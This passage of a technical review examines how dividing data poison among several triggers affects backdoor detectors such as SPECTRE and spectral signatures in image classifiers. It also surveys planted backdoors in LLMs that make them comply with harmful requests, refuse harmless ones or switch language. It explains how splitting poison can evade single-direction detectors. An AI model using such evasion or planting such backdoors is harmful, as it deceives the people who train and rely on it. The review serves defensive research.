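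They suggest that, in the hard cases, clean and poisoned representations merge before the layer they examined, but they didn't test other layers. If merging is the cause, it must depend on how the poison is divided, because SPECTRE succeeded at the same layer on the same pairs when the poison used one pixel.

The strength of the backdoor does not explain the spread in how many poisoned images SPECTRE found. With 125 poisoned images and three pixels, a single pixel worked about equally well for airplanes labelled as trucks (46%) and ships labelled as frogs (45%), but SPECTRE found 47 of the poisoned images in one case and 119 in the other.

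The poison that SPECTRE missed did less harm than SPECTRE's detection rate might suggest. With 500 poisoned images and three pixels, the combined pixels succeeded less than 15% of the time after retraining for eight of the nine pairs, including frogs labelled as birds, where 200 poisoned images remained. The exception was airplanes labelled as trucks, where 126 remained and the success rate was 58%. With 125 poisoned images, three pairs ended above 20%, and the worst was dogs labelled as cats, at 67%. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes. After SPECTRE removed all but five of the 500 one-pixel images from the dogs-to-cats attack, the network still classified 7% of marked dogs as cats.

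### Two waves are easier to find than one

The wave attacks give the opposite result for the spectral detector. Hayase and colleagues compared one wave pattern with two, one horizontal and one vertical, again using trucks labelled as deer:

| Poisoned images | Waves | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Success, one wave | Success, all waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 19 | 151 | 493 | 98% | 98% |
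| 500 | 2 | 176 | 172 | 499 | 90% | 99.6% |
| 250 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 249 | 96% | 96% |
| 250 | 2 | 10 | 63 | 248 | 81% | 98% |
| 125 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 123 | 91% | 91% |
| 125 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 124 | 50% | 88% |

With 500 images, the spectral detector's result rose from 19, well below the chance level of 68, to 176 when the poison was divided among more triggers. The simple model of equal, orthogonal shifts can't explain this increase, because in that model dividing the poison never increases the variance along any trigger's direction.

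One wave may be easier to detect than the other. If the added wave shifts representations further, or in a direction where clean deer vary a lot, the poison could reach the top of the spectrum even with half the images. The count of 176 is less than half of 500, so the detector may have found most of one wave's images and few of the other's. Hayase and colleagues report neither the counts for each wave nor an attack that uses the added wave alone, so we can't tell from their results whether one wave is easier to detect.

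The ablation shows that the poison had moved into high-variance directions. Even without whitening, scoring several directions recovered most of the two-wave poison, but no more of the one-wave poison than the plain detector found. With only 250 poisoned images, scoring several directions didn't help with two waves either, so the effect depends on having enough poison.

SPECTRE's results barely changed from one wave to two until there were very few poisoned images. With 31 poisoned images, it removed 28 when they all used one wave and none when they were divided between two. Without a defence, the one-wave attack succeeded 32% of the time and the two-wave attack 6%, so the divided backdoor was hardly working with so few images.

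### What dividing the poison costs the attacker

An attacker who divides the poison gives each trigger fewer examples, and the network learns each one less well. In the attacks on deer with 500 images, the success rate of a single pixel fell from 94% to 83% and then 74%. Over the other nine pairs, the average fell from 98% to 80% between one pixel and three. With 125 images, it fell from 89% to 23%. (Two of these pairs, cars to horses and birds to dogs, list identical success rates in every row, which is probably a copying error, so the averages are approximate.)

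Most of this drop in success seems to come from having fewer images for each trigger, and little from competition between triggers. When two pixels shared 500 images, about 250 each, one pixel alone succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 89% for a single-pixel attack with 250 images. At about 125 images per pixel, the rates were 59% and 63%. The gap was large only at about 62 images per pixel, where the rates were 6% and 33%. Waves showed a somewhat larger gap than pixels at 125 images each, where one of two waves succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 91% for a single-wave attack.

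Showing all the triggers together restores much of the success rate lost by dividing the poison. With 500 images, showing three pixels at once succeeded 99% of the time, more often than the undivided attack's single pixel. With 125 images on the other nine pairs, combining the pixels raised the average success rate from 23% to 59%, still well below the undivided attack's 89%. Combining triggers helps one attacker who controls the test images, but not several independent attackers who each need their own trigger to work.

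The success rates for scarce poison are also noisy, because Hayase and colleagues trained only one network on each poisoned dataset. When deer were labelled as cars, with 125 poisoned images and three pixels, neither the spectral detector nor SPECTRE removed any poison. The two retrained networks therefore learned from the same 125 poisoned images as the undefended one, and the three networks differed only in the randomness of training and in which clean images the detectors had removed. Yet the success rate of the combined pixels was 54% without a defence, 66% after the spectral detector and 35% after SPECTRE. Variation of this size could explain why three pixels appeared to work better than two in the attacks on deer with 125 images.

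Li and colleagues tested whether an attack becomes less successful when its poison is divided among ten triggers of different kinds. Each attack poisoned 5,000 images, or 10% of CIFAR-10. Ten attacks used a single trigger each, and one divided the images among all ten triggers. On a ResNet-18 with one target class, the average success rate was 97.96% for the single-trigger attacks and 97.95% for the divided attack. Dividing the poison made almost no difference because 500 images per trigger was already plenty.

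Their other results show where scarcity begins to matter. They kept the ten triggers and reduced the total, averaging over two convolutional networks and two pretrained vision transformers:

| Total poisoned images | Images per trigger | Average success rate | Weakest trigger | Strongest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 98.5% | 94% | 100% |
| 500 | 50 | 83% | 46% | 100% |
| 250 | 25 | 64% | 12% | 98% |
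| 100 | 10 | 33% | 2% | 90% |

The strongest trigger at the two smallest totals was a pattern that a generator network tailors to each image. The kind of trigger therefore matters at least as much as the number of images that carry it. Li and colleagues tested whether defences could recognise or repair a backdoored model, but not whether a detector could find the poisoned examples.

### The scoring exponent

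SPECTRE compared values of α, the exponent in the quantum entropy score. With one pixel trigger, 2 and 4 worked best; with two, 4 did; and with three, 4, 8 and infinity tied for best. These results might suggest that more triggers call for a larger α, and so for fewer directions, but Dong and colleagues found the reverse in synthetic data.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the poison in SPECTRE's comparison also falls from 500 images to 62 as the number of triggers rises. Hayase and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that more triggers and less poison leave a weaker signature in fewer directions.

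The whitened one-pixel images did vary in many more directions than the three-pixel ones, which supports the part about the amount of poison. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of triggers, and because the three-pixel backdoor succeeded only 1% of the time, it is weak evidence about the geometry of three working triggers. Plots of a two-pixel attack with 500 images suggest that adding triggers has the opposite effect, because the poisoned images split into several distinct clusters after whitening, which would spread the signature over more directions. A proper test would keep 500 images and compare values of α for one, two and three pixels. Until then, the reason to use α = 4 is that it was best or tied for best in all three attacks.

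*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that models of program code required many eigenvectors at low poisoning rates and few at high rates. This agrees with the SPECTRE study, which also needed more dimensions when poison was scarce. The two results seem to conflict if the number of eigenvectors is compared with α, but it corresponds more closely to SPECTRE's k, the number of directions kept.

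### Limits of the design, and later experiments

Hayase and colleagues showed that dividing a fixed amount of poison among more triggers can defeat a detector that relies on one unwhitened direction, even while the backdoor keeps working. Robust whitening restored most of the lost detection when there was plenty of poison. Their experiments are weaker evidence about how detection changes with the number of triggers, because they used at most three triggers, small images, one network architecture and a known number of poisoned examples.

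Each attack with three pixels also includes pixels that the one-pixel attack never used, and Hayase and colleagues did not test those pixels alone. One is so close to the edge of the image that the random shifts used in training would push it out of view about a third of the time. The network therefore had fewer chances to learn it, so some of the apparent effect of dividing the poison may come from adding a weaker trigger. Finally, all the poisoned images in an attack came from a single class. Drawing them from many classes, as Li and colleagues do, might leave less of a shared signal for SPECTRE to find.

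Work from 2025 and 2026 has not filled these gaps. Huang and colleagues' test on CLIP kept the total number of poisoned images fixed, but also used at most three triggers. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested up to eight triggers with one target class, but the number of poisoned images increased with each added trigger.

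The closest recent experiment is in Zhao and Wressnegger's *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), which gave each poisoned CIFAR-10 image one of four triggers at random, or about 625 images per trigger at the default poisoning rate of 5%. Without a defence, a patch and an input-specific pattern each succeeded more than 99% of the time, a blended image 91% and a slight warping of the picture 76%. When used alone at the full 5%, each trigger succeeded at least 95% of the time, so most of the drop from sharing was in warping.

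Zhao and Wressnegger's defence adds up the uncertainty of the network's prediction for each image over many rounds of training. It keeps the images with the highest totals, because networks usually become confident about poisoned images early. When the triggers were mixed, the network took longer to become confident about poisoned images and the gap between poisoned and clean images narrowed, but the defence still reduced every trigger's success rate to about 2% or less. In the single-trigger tests it kept only 54% to 58% of the training set, so it removed much more than SPECTRE did. Zhao and Wressnegger don't report a detection rate for the mixed attack, and their method doesn't use representations.

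As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how well a detector based on representations finds a fixed amount of poison divided among more than three triggers. The experiment would be worth running because Li and colleagues' ten triggers had an average success rate of 83% with 500 poisoned images, the same number as in the running example. Nobody has reported how many of those 500 images SPECTRE would remove.

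## Experiments in which each added trigger brings more poison

In most experiments with more than three triggers, the total amount of poison grows with the number of triggers. This setup represents the situation of a defender who collects training data from the open web, where several attackers may each plant a backdoor at full strength without knowing about the others.

### One attack at a time and all at once

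Alex and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with each of seven attacks alone, and then with all seven together. Most of the attacks altered 500 images, or 1% of the training set, but one used an optimised trigger on only 25. (The rates listed for the separate attacks add up to about 6%, not the stated total of 8%. The paper also mentions an attack with 1,500 images, which would account for the difference.) They ran similar tests with six attacks on traffic signs and five on Imagenette, a set of about 9,500 larger photographs. The table gives the average attack success rate after each defence:

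| Defence | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | Traffic signs, alone | Traffic signs, together | Imagenette, alone | Imagenette, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 81% | 74% | 89% | 74% | 73% |
| Activation clustering | 66% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 47% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 22% | 46% | 51% | 81% | 44% | 31% |
| BaDLoss | 4% | 8% | 33% | 10% | 13% | 19% |

BaDLoss, the paper's own defence, uses training loss. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, both representation-based detectors did worse against simultaneous attacks, but spectral signatures did better on Imagenette.

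On CIFAR-10, a few attacks caused most of the decline in the defenses' performance. After spectral filtering, the success rate of a faint dimple pattern rose from 2% when used alone to nearly 100% when combined with the other attacks, and that of the 25-image attack rose from 34% to 95%. These two account for over nine tenths of the increase in the average success rate, and the other five changed by about 8 points or less. Activation clustering had already failed against most of the attacks when they were used alone. The average success rate against it rose mainly because it no longer stopped a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies, the one attack it had stopped before.

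Alex and colleagues expected this decline because a class with several attacks no longer splits neatly into one clean and one poisoned group. But it is unclear whether any class in their experiments had more than one trigger. In their August 2024 preprint, they wrote that all attacks had different target classes. In the version published in 2025, they wrote that they drew the targets at random and allowed repeats, yet the CIFAR-10 results for these detectors are identical in both versions. If the later account is right, there was a 94% chance that at least two of the seven attacks shared a target class.

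Attacks with separate targets can still affect one another through the network. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the other attacks. The preprint suggests that a patch trigger in the same corner made the network sensitive to that area. This interaction also accounts for part of the rise in the traffic-sign averages, since a low success rate counts in the defence's favour even when the attack would have failed without the defence.

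The removal budget makes the comparison even harder. Spectral signatures always discarded 15% of the data, or 7,500 images on CIFAR-10, which is fifteen times the poison in a typical single attack but less than twice the poison in the combined one. If the detector takes its 15% from each class separately, it removes only 900 images from a class with 5,000 clean images and two 500-image attacks, so it misses at least 100 of the 1,000 poisoned images even with a perfect ranking.

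BaDLoss uses each example's loss, a measure of prediction error, instead of its representation. It trains a network for 30 passes through the data and records every example's loss after each pass. It then compares each example's sequence of losses with those of the 50 most similar examples among 250 known to be clean, and discards the 40% of the data that differ most. This can catch triggers that the network learns either unusually fast or unusually slowly.

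On traffic signs with all six attacks present, BaDLoss removed 95.1% of the poisoned examples. About 10% of the data was poisoned, so the 40% removal budget implies that it also removed about a third of the clean examples. It removed 52.5% of clean examples in the rarest classes and 25.5% in the most common ones.

Much of BaDLoss's advantage over spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 may come from discarding more of the data, 40% rather than 15%. When BaDLoss discarded only 20%, the seven attacks still had an average success rate of 60%, compared with 46% after spectral signatures discarded 15%. Alex and colleagues did not test spectral signatures with 40% of the data discarded.

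### Ten triggers, with one target or many

In the main setting of the multi-trigger study by Li and colleagues, called "parallel", the poisoned images are split equally among all ten triggers at every poisoning rate. A higher rate therefore adds poisoned images but no triggers.

These experiments vary the target. Replacing a shared target with a rule that moved each image to the next class lowered the average success rate from 98.5% to 88% with 500 images per trigger, from 83% to 38% with 50, and from 33% to 3% with ten. The next-class rule is harder to learn because the network has to recognise the original class as well as the trigger.

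Li and colleagues also plotted the poisoned images' representations with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. Triggers that shared a target formed distinct clusters, some compact and some large, but triggers under the next-class rule formed no meaningful clusters. This supports treating several triggers in one class as several groups, although distances and directions in a t-SNE plot are not reliable.

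In the sequential setting, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in stages of ten epochs and introduced a new trigger at each stage. A one-pixel trigger succeeded 92% of the time at first, 41% after the network had learned a checkerboard patch, and 2% after it had learned an optimised patch. Almost all the triggers weakened in this way, so the order of the triggers matters as well as their number.

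It is unclear whether the total amount of poison grew in this experiment. The paper's formulas keep the earlier poisoned images in the training set and add new ones, but its threat model describes attackers who stack their triggers on the same images. Stacking would make it easier to explain why the earlier backdoors faded, since the same triggers coexisted when the network was trained on all of them from the start.

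Some triggers also activated other triggers' backdoors. One attack uses a generator to tailor its trigger pattern to each image. The optimised patch activated that attack's backdoor 94% of the time, and the generator's patterns activated the patch's backdoor 79% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the triggers' pixels.

A third setting, called hybrid, blends four triggers into each poisoned image, so the number of poisoned images doesn't depend on the number of triggers. The four triggers together succeeded at least 90% of the time, but by the end of training two of them worked only 53% and 21% of the time on their own.

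The study's four detectors of backdoored models (Neural Cleanse, MMBD, UMD and RNP-U) performed well when all ten triggers shared a target. Their AUROC fell by nearly 50% under the next-class rule and by about 40% when the targets were random.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign any image to that class, and it flags a class if this change is unusually small. When every class is a target, no class stands out, so the method flags none. Alex and colleagues found the same weakness on traffic signs, where a cleaning procedure based on Neural Cleanse reduced the average attack success rate from 74% to 10% for attacks in isolation but had no effect when the attacks were combined. SCAn has a similar limit because it compares each class with the median class, so the number of target classes matters more for these methods than the number of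 triggers.

Repairing the network was also harder with many targets. After adversarial neuron pruning, which disables neurons that seem to support a backdoor, the average attack success rate was 10% with a shared target and 68% under the next-class rule.

### A defender who already has the triggers

Chatterjee and colleagues tested two to eight triggers with one shared target on CIFAR-10 in November 2026. Each trigger poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set, so eight triggers at the highest rate poisoned 80% of it.

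Their defence doesn't search the training data for poison. The defender has a small set of clean inputs and another set of inputs that carry the attack's triggers, and uses them to correct the network's representations at run time. The paper calls this a "near-oracle" assumption. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the mean representation of the clean inputs at the last convolutional layer.
2. Subtract this mean from the representation of each triggered input, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix X.
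3. Find the top k right singular vectors of X, and make them the columns of a matrix V.
4. For every new input with representation h, replace h with h − γVVᵀh.

VVᵀh is the part of h that lies in the k directions. The defence uses γ = 0.78, so it removes 78% of that part.

To choose k, Chatterjee and colleagues use the participation ratio. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of X, the ratio is

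PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

The ratio measures how many directions carry a substantial part of the energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values. Four directions with equal energy have a ratio of 4. If one direction has energy 13 and three others have energy 1 each, the ratio is 16²/172, or about 1.5, because the first direction has most of the energy.

The paper sets k to 18 on this basis, and tests the choice on a ResNet-18 with four triggers at 5% each:

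| Directions suppressed | Share of energy | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 94.2% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 94.1% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 62.2% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 78.1% | 92.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 57.0% | 1.2% |

The energies in this table give a participation ratio between about 20 and 31, so the measured success rates are better evidence for choosing 18 than the formula is.

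The participation ratio does not count triggers, because four triggers have at most four separate mean shifts and the remaining energy comes from differences between the images that carry them. The table shows that one direction is not enough to disable four backdoors, but there are no results for two to nine directions, so four might have been enough.

Chatterjee and colleagues also scored inputs by their alignment with the top direction. The AUROC for separating triggered inputs from clean ones fell from 0.985 with two triggers to 0.942 with eight, so the chance of ranking a random triggered input below a random clean one rose almost fourfold, from 1.5% to 5.8%. They nevertheless conclude that detection strength does not fall, because the gap between the two groups' median scores, relative to the spread of the clean scores, was nearly constant from four triggers onwards. The tails of the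 two groups' scores can overlap more even when that gap is stable.

These values are also hard to compare with those of detectors that examine one class at a time. The method measures differences from the mean of clean inputs from all classes, not just the target class, so a triggered input will stand out partly because the network classifies it as the target class. If the clean inputs came evenly from the ten classes, a score that detected only this classification would rank triggered inputs above nine tenths of the clean ones and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.95. Values between 0.942 and 0.985 are therefore weak evidence that the score detects triggers. A filter for training data has the harder task of separating the poison from clean examples with the same label.

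The same problem affects a test with triggers the defender had not seen. When the defender's samples carried four of the eight triggers, the defence reduced the success rate of those four to 0.9% and of the other four to 2.1%. It may work on the unseen triggers because the triggers share directions of their own, or because it suppresses features that mark any member of the target class. Accuracy on clean images of the target class would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only overall accuracy.

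Averaged over all trigger counts and poisoning rates, the full defence left attack success rates between 1.3% and 2.6% on four convolutional networks, while spectral signatures left between 12.4% and 18.2%. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the difference to spectral signatures' reliance on one direction per class, but the amount of poison could also explain it. With two triggers at 5% each, poisoned images make up half of the target class, and with eight at 10% they make up at least 89%. Poison made up half of the class or more in 14 of the 21 combinations of trigger count and rate, and the squared spectral score breaks down at that level. Spectral signatures also had access to triggered samples, so these results don't show how well the method works without them.

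*Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from October, extends the range to nine triggers. The method again screens inputs at run time, after a calibration step that applies each trigger to clean images. It projects a representation onto the leading singular directions, converts the result into a 64-bit code and 30 counts of bits that occur together, and combines the scores of six anomaly detectors. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.985, compared with 0.967 for the Mahalanobis distance alone and 0.896 for an ensemble reduced to a single expert. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to between about 0% and 2% for every number of triggers from one to nine, but the paper does not report AUROC by number of triggers.

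For two to eight triggers, the tables of clean accuracy after defence in the October and November papers agree to the second decimal in all 126 entries, although the defences differ. Two separate experiments would almost never produce such a match. The November paper also lists the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with four triggers at 5% as 94.0% in one table and 98.4% in another. The first figure comes from validation images and the second from test images, but such a large gap would be unusual. Until someone repeats the experiments, both papers' results deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

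### Do added triggers reinforce the signal?

The November paper reports that the average displacement of triggered representations grew as the number of triggers rose from two to eight, with most of the growth between three and four. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that additional triggers "reinforce, rather than dilute" the malicious signal. But each new trigger in these experiments came with at least 500 poisoned images of its own. Li and colleagues found that ten triggers with 500 images each all worked well, so there was little reason to expect dilution. The November paper also describes the measured samples as containing n triggers. If each sample contained all n at once, the displacement could have grown just because the input had more triggers in it.

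The mixture calculation shows how much it matters, for a detector that uses only the poisoned class, whether added triggers bring more poison or split a fixed amount. Suppose two triggers have 500 images each in a class with 5,000 clean images, and their shifts are at right angles. Each trigger then makes up 8.3% of the class. With eight triggers of 500 images, each makes up 5.6%, and the variance that separates one trigger from another falls by a third. If eight triggers instead share the original 1,000 images, each makes up 2.1%, and this variance falls by three quarters. Triggers with similar shifts would reinforce one another when each brings its own 500 images.

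The pixel attacks by Hayase and colleagues allow a direct comparison of the designs. Dividing 500 poisoned images between two pixels, instead of using one pixel for all of them, cut the spectral detector's detection rate from 94% to 34%. But adding a second pixel with 250 more images to an attack that had one pixel and 250 images cut the rate only from 41% to 34%.

| | Fixed total | Fixed per trigger |
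|---|---|---|
| Situation it represents | One attacker spreads a limited amount of poison | Several attackers each add their own |
| Each trigger's share of the class, from two triggers to eight | 8.3% to 2.1% | 8.3% to 5.6% |
| Total poisoned share of the class | 16.7% throughout | 16.7% to 44.4% |
| Spectral signatures, from one pixel to two | 94% to 34% detected | 41% to 34% detected |
| SPECTRE, from one pixel to two | 100% to 99% detected | 99.6% to 99% detected |
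| Largest test with one target class and a detection measure | Three triggers | Eight triggers, with triggered samples available to the defender |
| Main complication | Each backdoor may become too weak to work | Poison may outnumber clean examples or exceed the removal budget |

The claim of reinforcement is therefore compatible with the decline in detection when the total number of poisoned images is fixed. In the pixel attacks, much of the spectral detector's apparent decline after a second trigger was added came from halving the number of images that carried the first.

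Outside image classification, *TraceGuard* (2026) also suggests that the number of attacks alone does not determine how hard they are to detect. It tests a filter for image–text training data on 100,000 pairs, with the number of poisoned pairs fixed at 600. The poison came from either two or four attacks, and one of the four-attack mixtures divided it unevenly to check whether the filter would overlook the smaller attacks. The filter could recover several attacks at once, but a single set of suspected examples did not always cover every attack present.

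## Whether different triggers move representations the same way

In the mixture calculation, splitting poison among many triggers helps an attacker only if the triggers shift representations in different directions. Several studies provide evidence about how similar the shifts are, but none reports the cosine between shifts for triggers that share a target class.

### A different trigger in every example

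The most extreme way to divide poison is to give every example its own trigger. Qi and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10. ISSBA hides a different invisible pattern in each image, and the input-aware "Dynamic" attack uses a generator network to tailor a pattern to each image. The classifier was a ResNet-20, a small network whose last representation has 64 dimensions. The table gives detection rates, with the approximate chance baseline for the removal budget:

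| Attack | Poisoned images | Chance | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | 150 | 4% | 63.5% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 300 | 9% | 19.3% | 99.7% |
| Dynamic | 150 | 4% | 87.8% | 99.8% |
| Dynamic | 300 | 9% | 72.3% | 100% |

These rates are upper bounds, because Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without random changes to the images and reported whichever gave better detection. Even so, the shifts produced by the 150 triggers were clearly not all unrelated.

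The spectral detector's results are lower than SPECTRE's, but they are better evidence that different triggers move representations the same way. SPECTRE can weight many directions, so it could catch poisoned examples scattered in all directions as long as they lay far from the clean ones. The spectral detector uses only one direction. If the 150 shifts had pointed in random directions in 64 dimensions, only about 1/64 of their squared length would have fallen along any one direction, and the detector would probably have done little better than chance.

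It is unclear why the spectral detector found a smaller share of the ISSBA images when there were more of them. Each figure averages only three runs, and in some of those runs the top direction may have reflected ordinary variation instead. The damage done by the missed images also differed greatly between triggers. With 150 poisoned images, the detector left about 55 ISSBA images in the data, and the attack then succeeded 1% of the time. It left only about 18 Dynamic images, but that attack still succeeded 72% of the time.

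Triggers that look different in the input can therefore still move representations in similar ways. But these attacks are less diverse than they look. A single trained network generates all the patterns in each attack, so the patterns may share features that a classifier can learn as one signal.

In an appendix, Qi and colleagues tested triggers that are separate by design. They kept the total at 150 poisoned images and divided them among four different patches, one per image. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images, SCAn 92.0%, spectral signatures 62.7% and activation clustering none. With a single patch, all four detectors removed at least 98%. The four patches were fainter than the single one, so their number may not be the only cause of the difference. When they divided 150 images among several independent pixels instead, SPECTRE removed only 64.0% and spectral signatures 33.3%,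 which suggests that some kinds of trigger converge less than others.

On a traffic-sign dataset, SPECTRE removed none of the Dynamic images, while spectral signatures removed 96.2% of them, along with 17.8% of the clean images. Image-specific triggers were probably not the reason, since SPECTRE also removed none of the poisoned images when the trigger was a blended image or worked only on one source class. SPECTRE filters only the class with the highest quantum entropy score, and it may have chosen the wrong class.

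### One region in an image classifier

The March 2026 study *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* measured representations directly in two image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. It used the 512 numbers that each network computes at its average-pooling layer, just before classification. For each backdoored network, it subtracted the mean representation of clean images from the mean representation of the same images with the trigger. The network's "backdoor direction", d, is this difference scaled to length one.

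To check the direction, the researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 images without the trigger and moved their representations along d inside a ResNet-18. The average probability of the attacker's target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

The paper also argues that many other patterns must activate the same backdoor. The last layer gives each class a score by multiplying the representation by a vector of weights. If a change to the image moves its representation by δ, the score of the target class changes by

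w_t·δ = v(d·δ) + r,

where w_t is the target's weight vector, v is the part of w_t that lies along d, and r collects the contributions of all other directions. The paper finds that v is large and expects r to be small because the space has many dimensions. Any change that moves the representation far enough along d should then produce the target label, whatever it looks like. Since the network compresses thousands of pixel values into 512 numbers, many different changes can do this.

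The abstract calls this a proof, but the paper states no theorem. The argument depends on an expectation about r and on the assumption that most small disturbances don't switch the backdoor off. The experiments partly support the argument, since patterns that looked unlike the planted trigger sent 63% to 100% of images to the target class. But the paper defines the backdoor region as every representation that the last layer assigns to the target class, which includes ordinary members of that class. Two patterns could both move representations into this region and still leave them far apart. The paper also acknowledges that reaching the target label doesn't prove that a pattern used the backdoor. Each network had only one planted trigger, so the experiments don't compare the shifts caused by two planted triggers.

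### Why triggers might converge

There is a good reason to expect some convergence, because every trigger with the same target has to produce the same output through the same final layer. For a poisoned example with target t, training pushes the representation in the direction

w_t − Σ p_j w_j,

where p_j is the probability that the network currently gives to class j. The trigger doesn't appear in this expression. A pixel and a stripe on similar trucks therefore both get pushed towards "deer" in the same way.

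The network pushes clean deer images the same way as poisoned ones. A detector that examines one class compares poisoned examples with clean examples of the target class, so it can't use what they have in common to tell them apart. With ten classes, the label depends only on the differences between the final layer's ten scores, and these differences depend on at most nine of the 512 directions in the representation. Triggers can differ in the other 503 without affecting the output.

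The cosine between the shifts two triggers cause can depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose the mean of the clean deer lies 10 units from the mean of the clean trucks. Two triggers each move the mean of the trucks they mark to a point 3 units from the deer mean, in directions at right angles to each other and to the line between the classes. The two shifts have a cosine of 100/109, or about 0.92, when measured from the clean truck mean, but zero when measured from the clean deer mean. If both groups also kept a common trace of "truck" 3 units long, the cosine measured from the deer mean would be 0.5.

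*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* measures its backdoor direction from images without the trigger, which is the first kind of measurement. A detector depends on the second kind, which compares poisoned examples with clean members of the target class. In that comparison, a component common to different triggers can come only from something that the clean members lack, such as traces of the source class or an unusually strong push towards the target. Li and colleagues' plots suggest that this component is limited when triggers are of different kinds, because their ten triggers formed separate clusters even though they shared a target.

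### Backdoors with different outputs

If different triggers move representations the same way because they share an output, triggers with different outputs should move them less similarly. Researchers can test this in language models, where a trigger can make the model change language, refuse a request or repeat a fixed sentence.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They examined the residual stream, the running representation to which each layer adds its output, using sparse autoencoders, which express a representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, the dictionary had about 65,000 features, and autoencoders were available for layers 9, 18 and 27.

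The researchers planted three source backdoors, each in its own copy of the model. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password and one made it produce a fixed sentence. For each backdoor, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the backdoored copy and the original, and listed the ten features that differed most between the two. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Random lists of ten from such a large dictionary would almost never overlap, but similar fine-tuning might change the same features even without a backdoor.

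Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested the five features on backdoors that had not been used to find those features. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%. It also reduced success by 79% for a backdoor that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, and by 44% for one that made the model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing another feature eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. The backdoors evidently rely on some of the same mechanisms, but no single feature controls all of them.

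The overlap also had limits. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, the best feature reduced its success by only 42%. In another test, a model learned to associate a year with one country and then favoured that country in unrelated answers. The five features neither responded strongly nor reliably stopped this behaviour. The only two features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

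Studying how backdoors interact requires putting them in one network rather than in separate copies. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, each with eight backdoors. Each trigger consisted of three rare words, and the outputs included French, German, capital letters and two fixed sentences. The Gaperon models already had the French and German backdoors from their original training, so the researchers added only the other six. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked. In Llama 3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also disabled the French one, while unlearning one of the fixed sentences left the French backdoor almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the model unlearned other kinds.

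To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each unlearning run changed the activations of every attention head and MLP block. Unlearning one backdoor also suppressed a second when it changed these components by about as much as unlearning the second directly. The mean rank correlation between the mismatch in these changes and the second backdoor's remaining attack success was 0.875 to 0.945 on four models, and 0.721 on Gaperon-8B.

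This measure records how much each component changes but not in which direction, so two runs could match closely on it and still move representations in opposite directions. Bouger and colleagues also point out that all the triggers had the same form. The model may simply have learned to ignore strings of three rare words.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares directions in Gaperon models, whose developers had planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. In the model with 8 billion parameters, at least five of the ten attention heads that mattered most for one trigger were also among the top ten for the other. But the cosine between the average French and German outputs of the head that overlapped most was relatively close to zero. The cosine between a trigger and ordinary text in the same language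 was higher, between 0.13 and 0.80 across model sizes. Two triggers can therefore act through the same components and still move representations in different directions when their outputs differ.

### Similar triggers with the same target

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several triggers the same purpose. They trained Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 2.5-3B to classify text, with three two-word names as triggers and 150 poisoned examples for each trigger. Every trigger's success rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its rate when used alone. They conclude that the triggers occupy "distinct and non-conflicting regions" of the model's representation space.

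A second experiment led them to an almost opposite conclusion. They trained models on one name together with other triggers, and varied how close the other triggers were to that name in the input embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to words before its first layer. They then tested incomplete or broken-up versions of the name. The table gives success rates for Llama 3.2-3B:

| Test input | Name alone in training | With close triggers | With moderately close triggers | With distant triggers |
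|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| First word only | 42.7% | 70.9% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| Name split by 20 other tokens | 43.7% | 86.4% | 65.3% | 45.7% |

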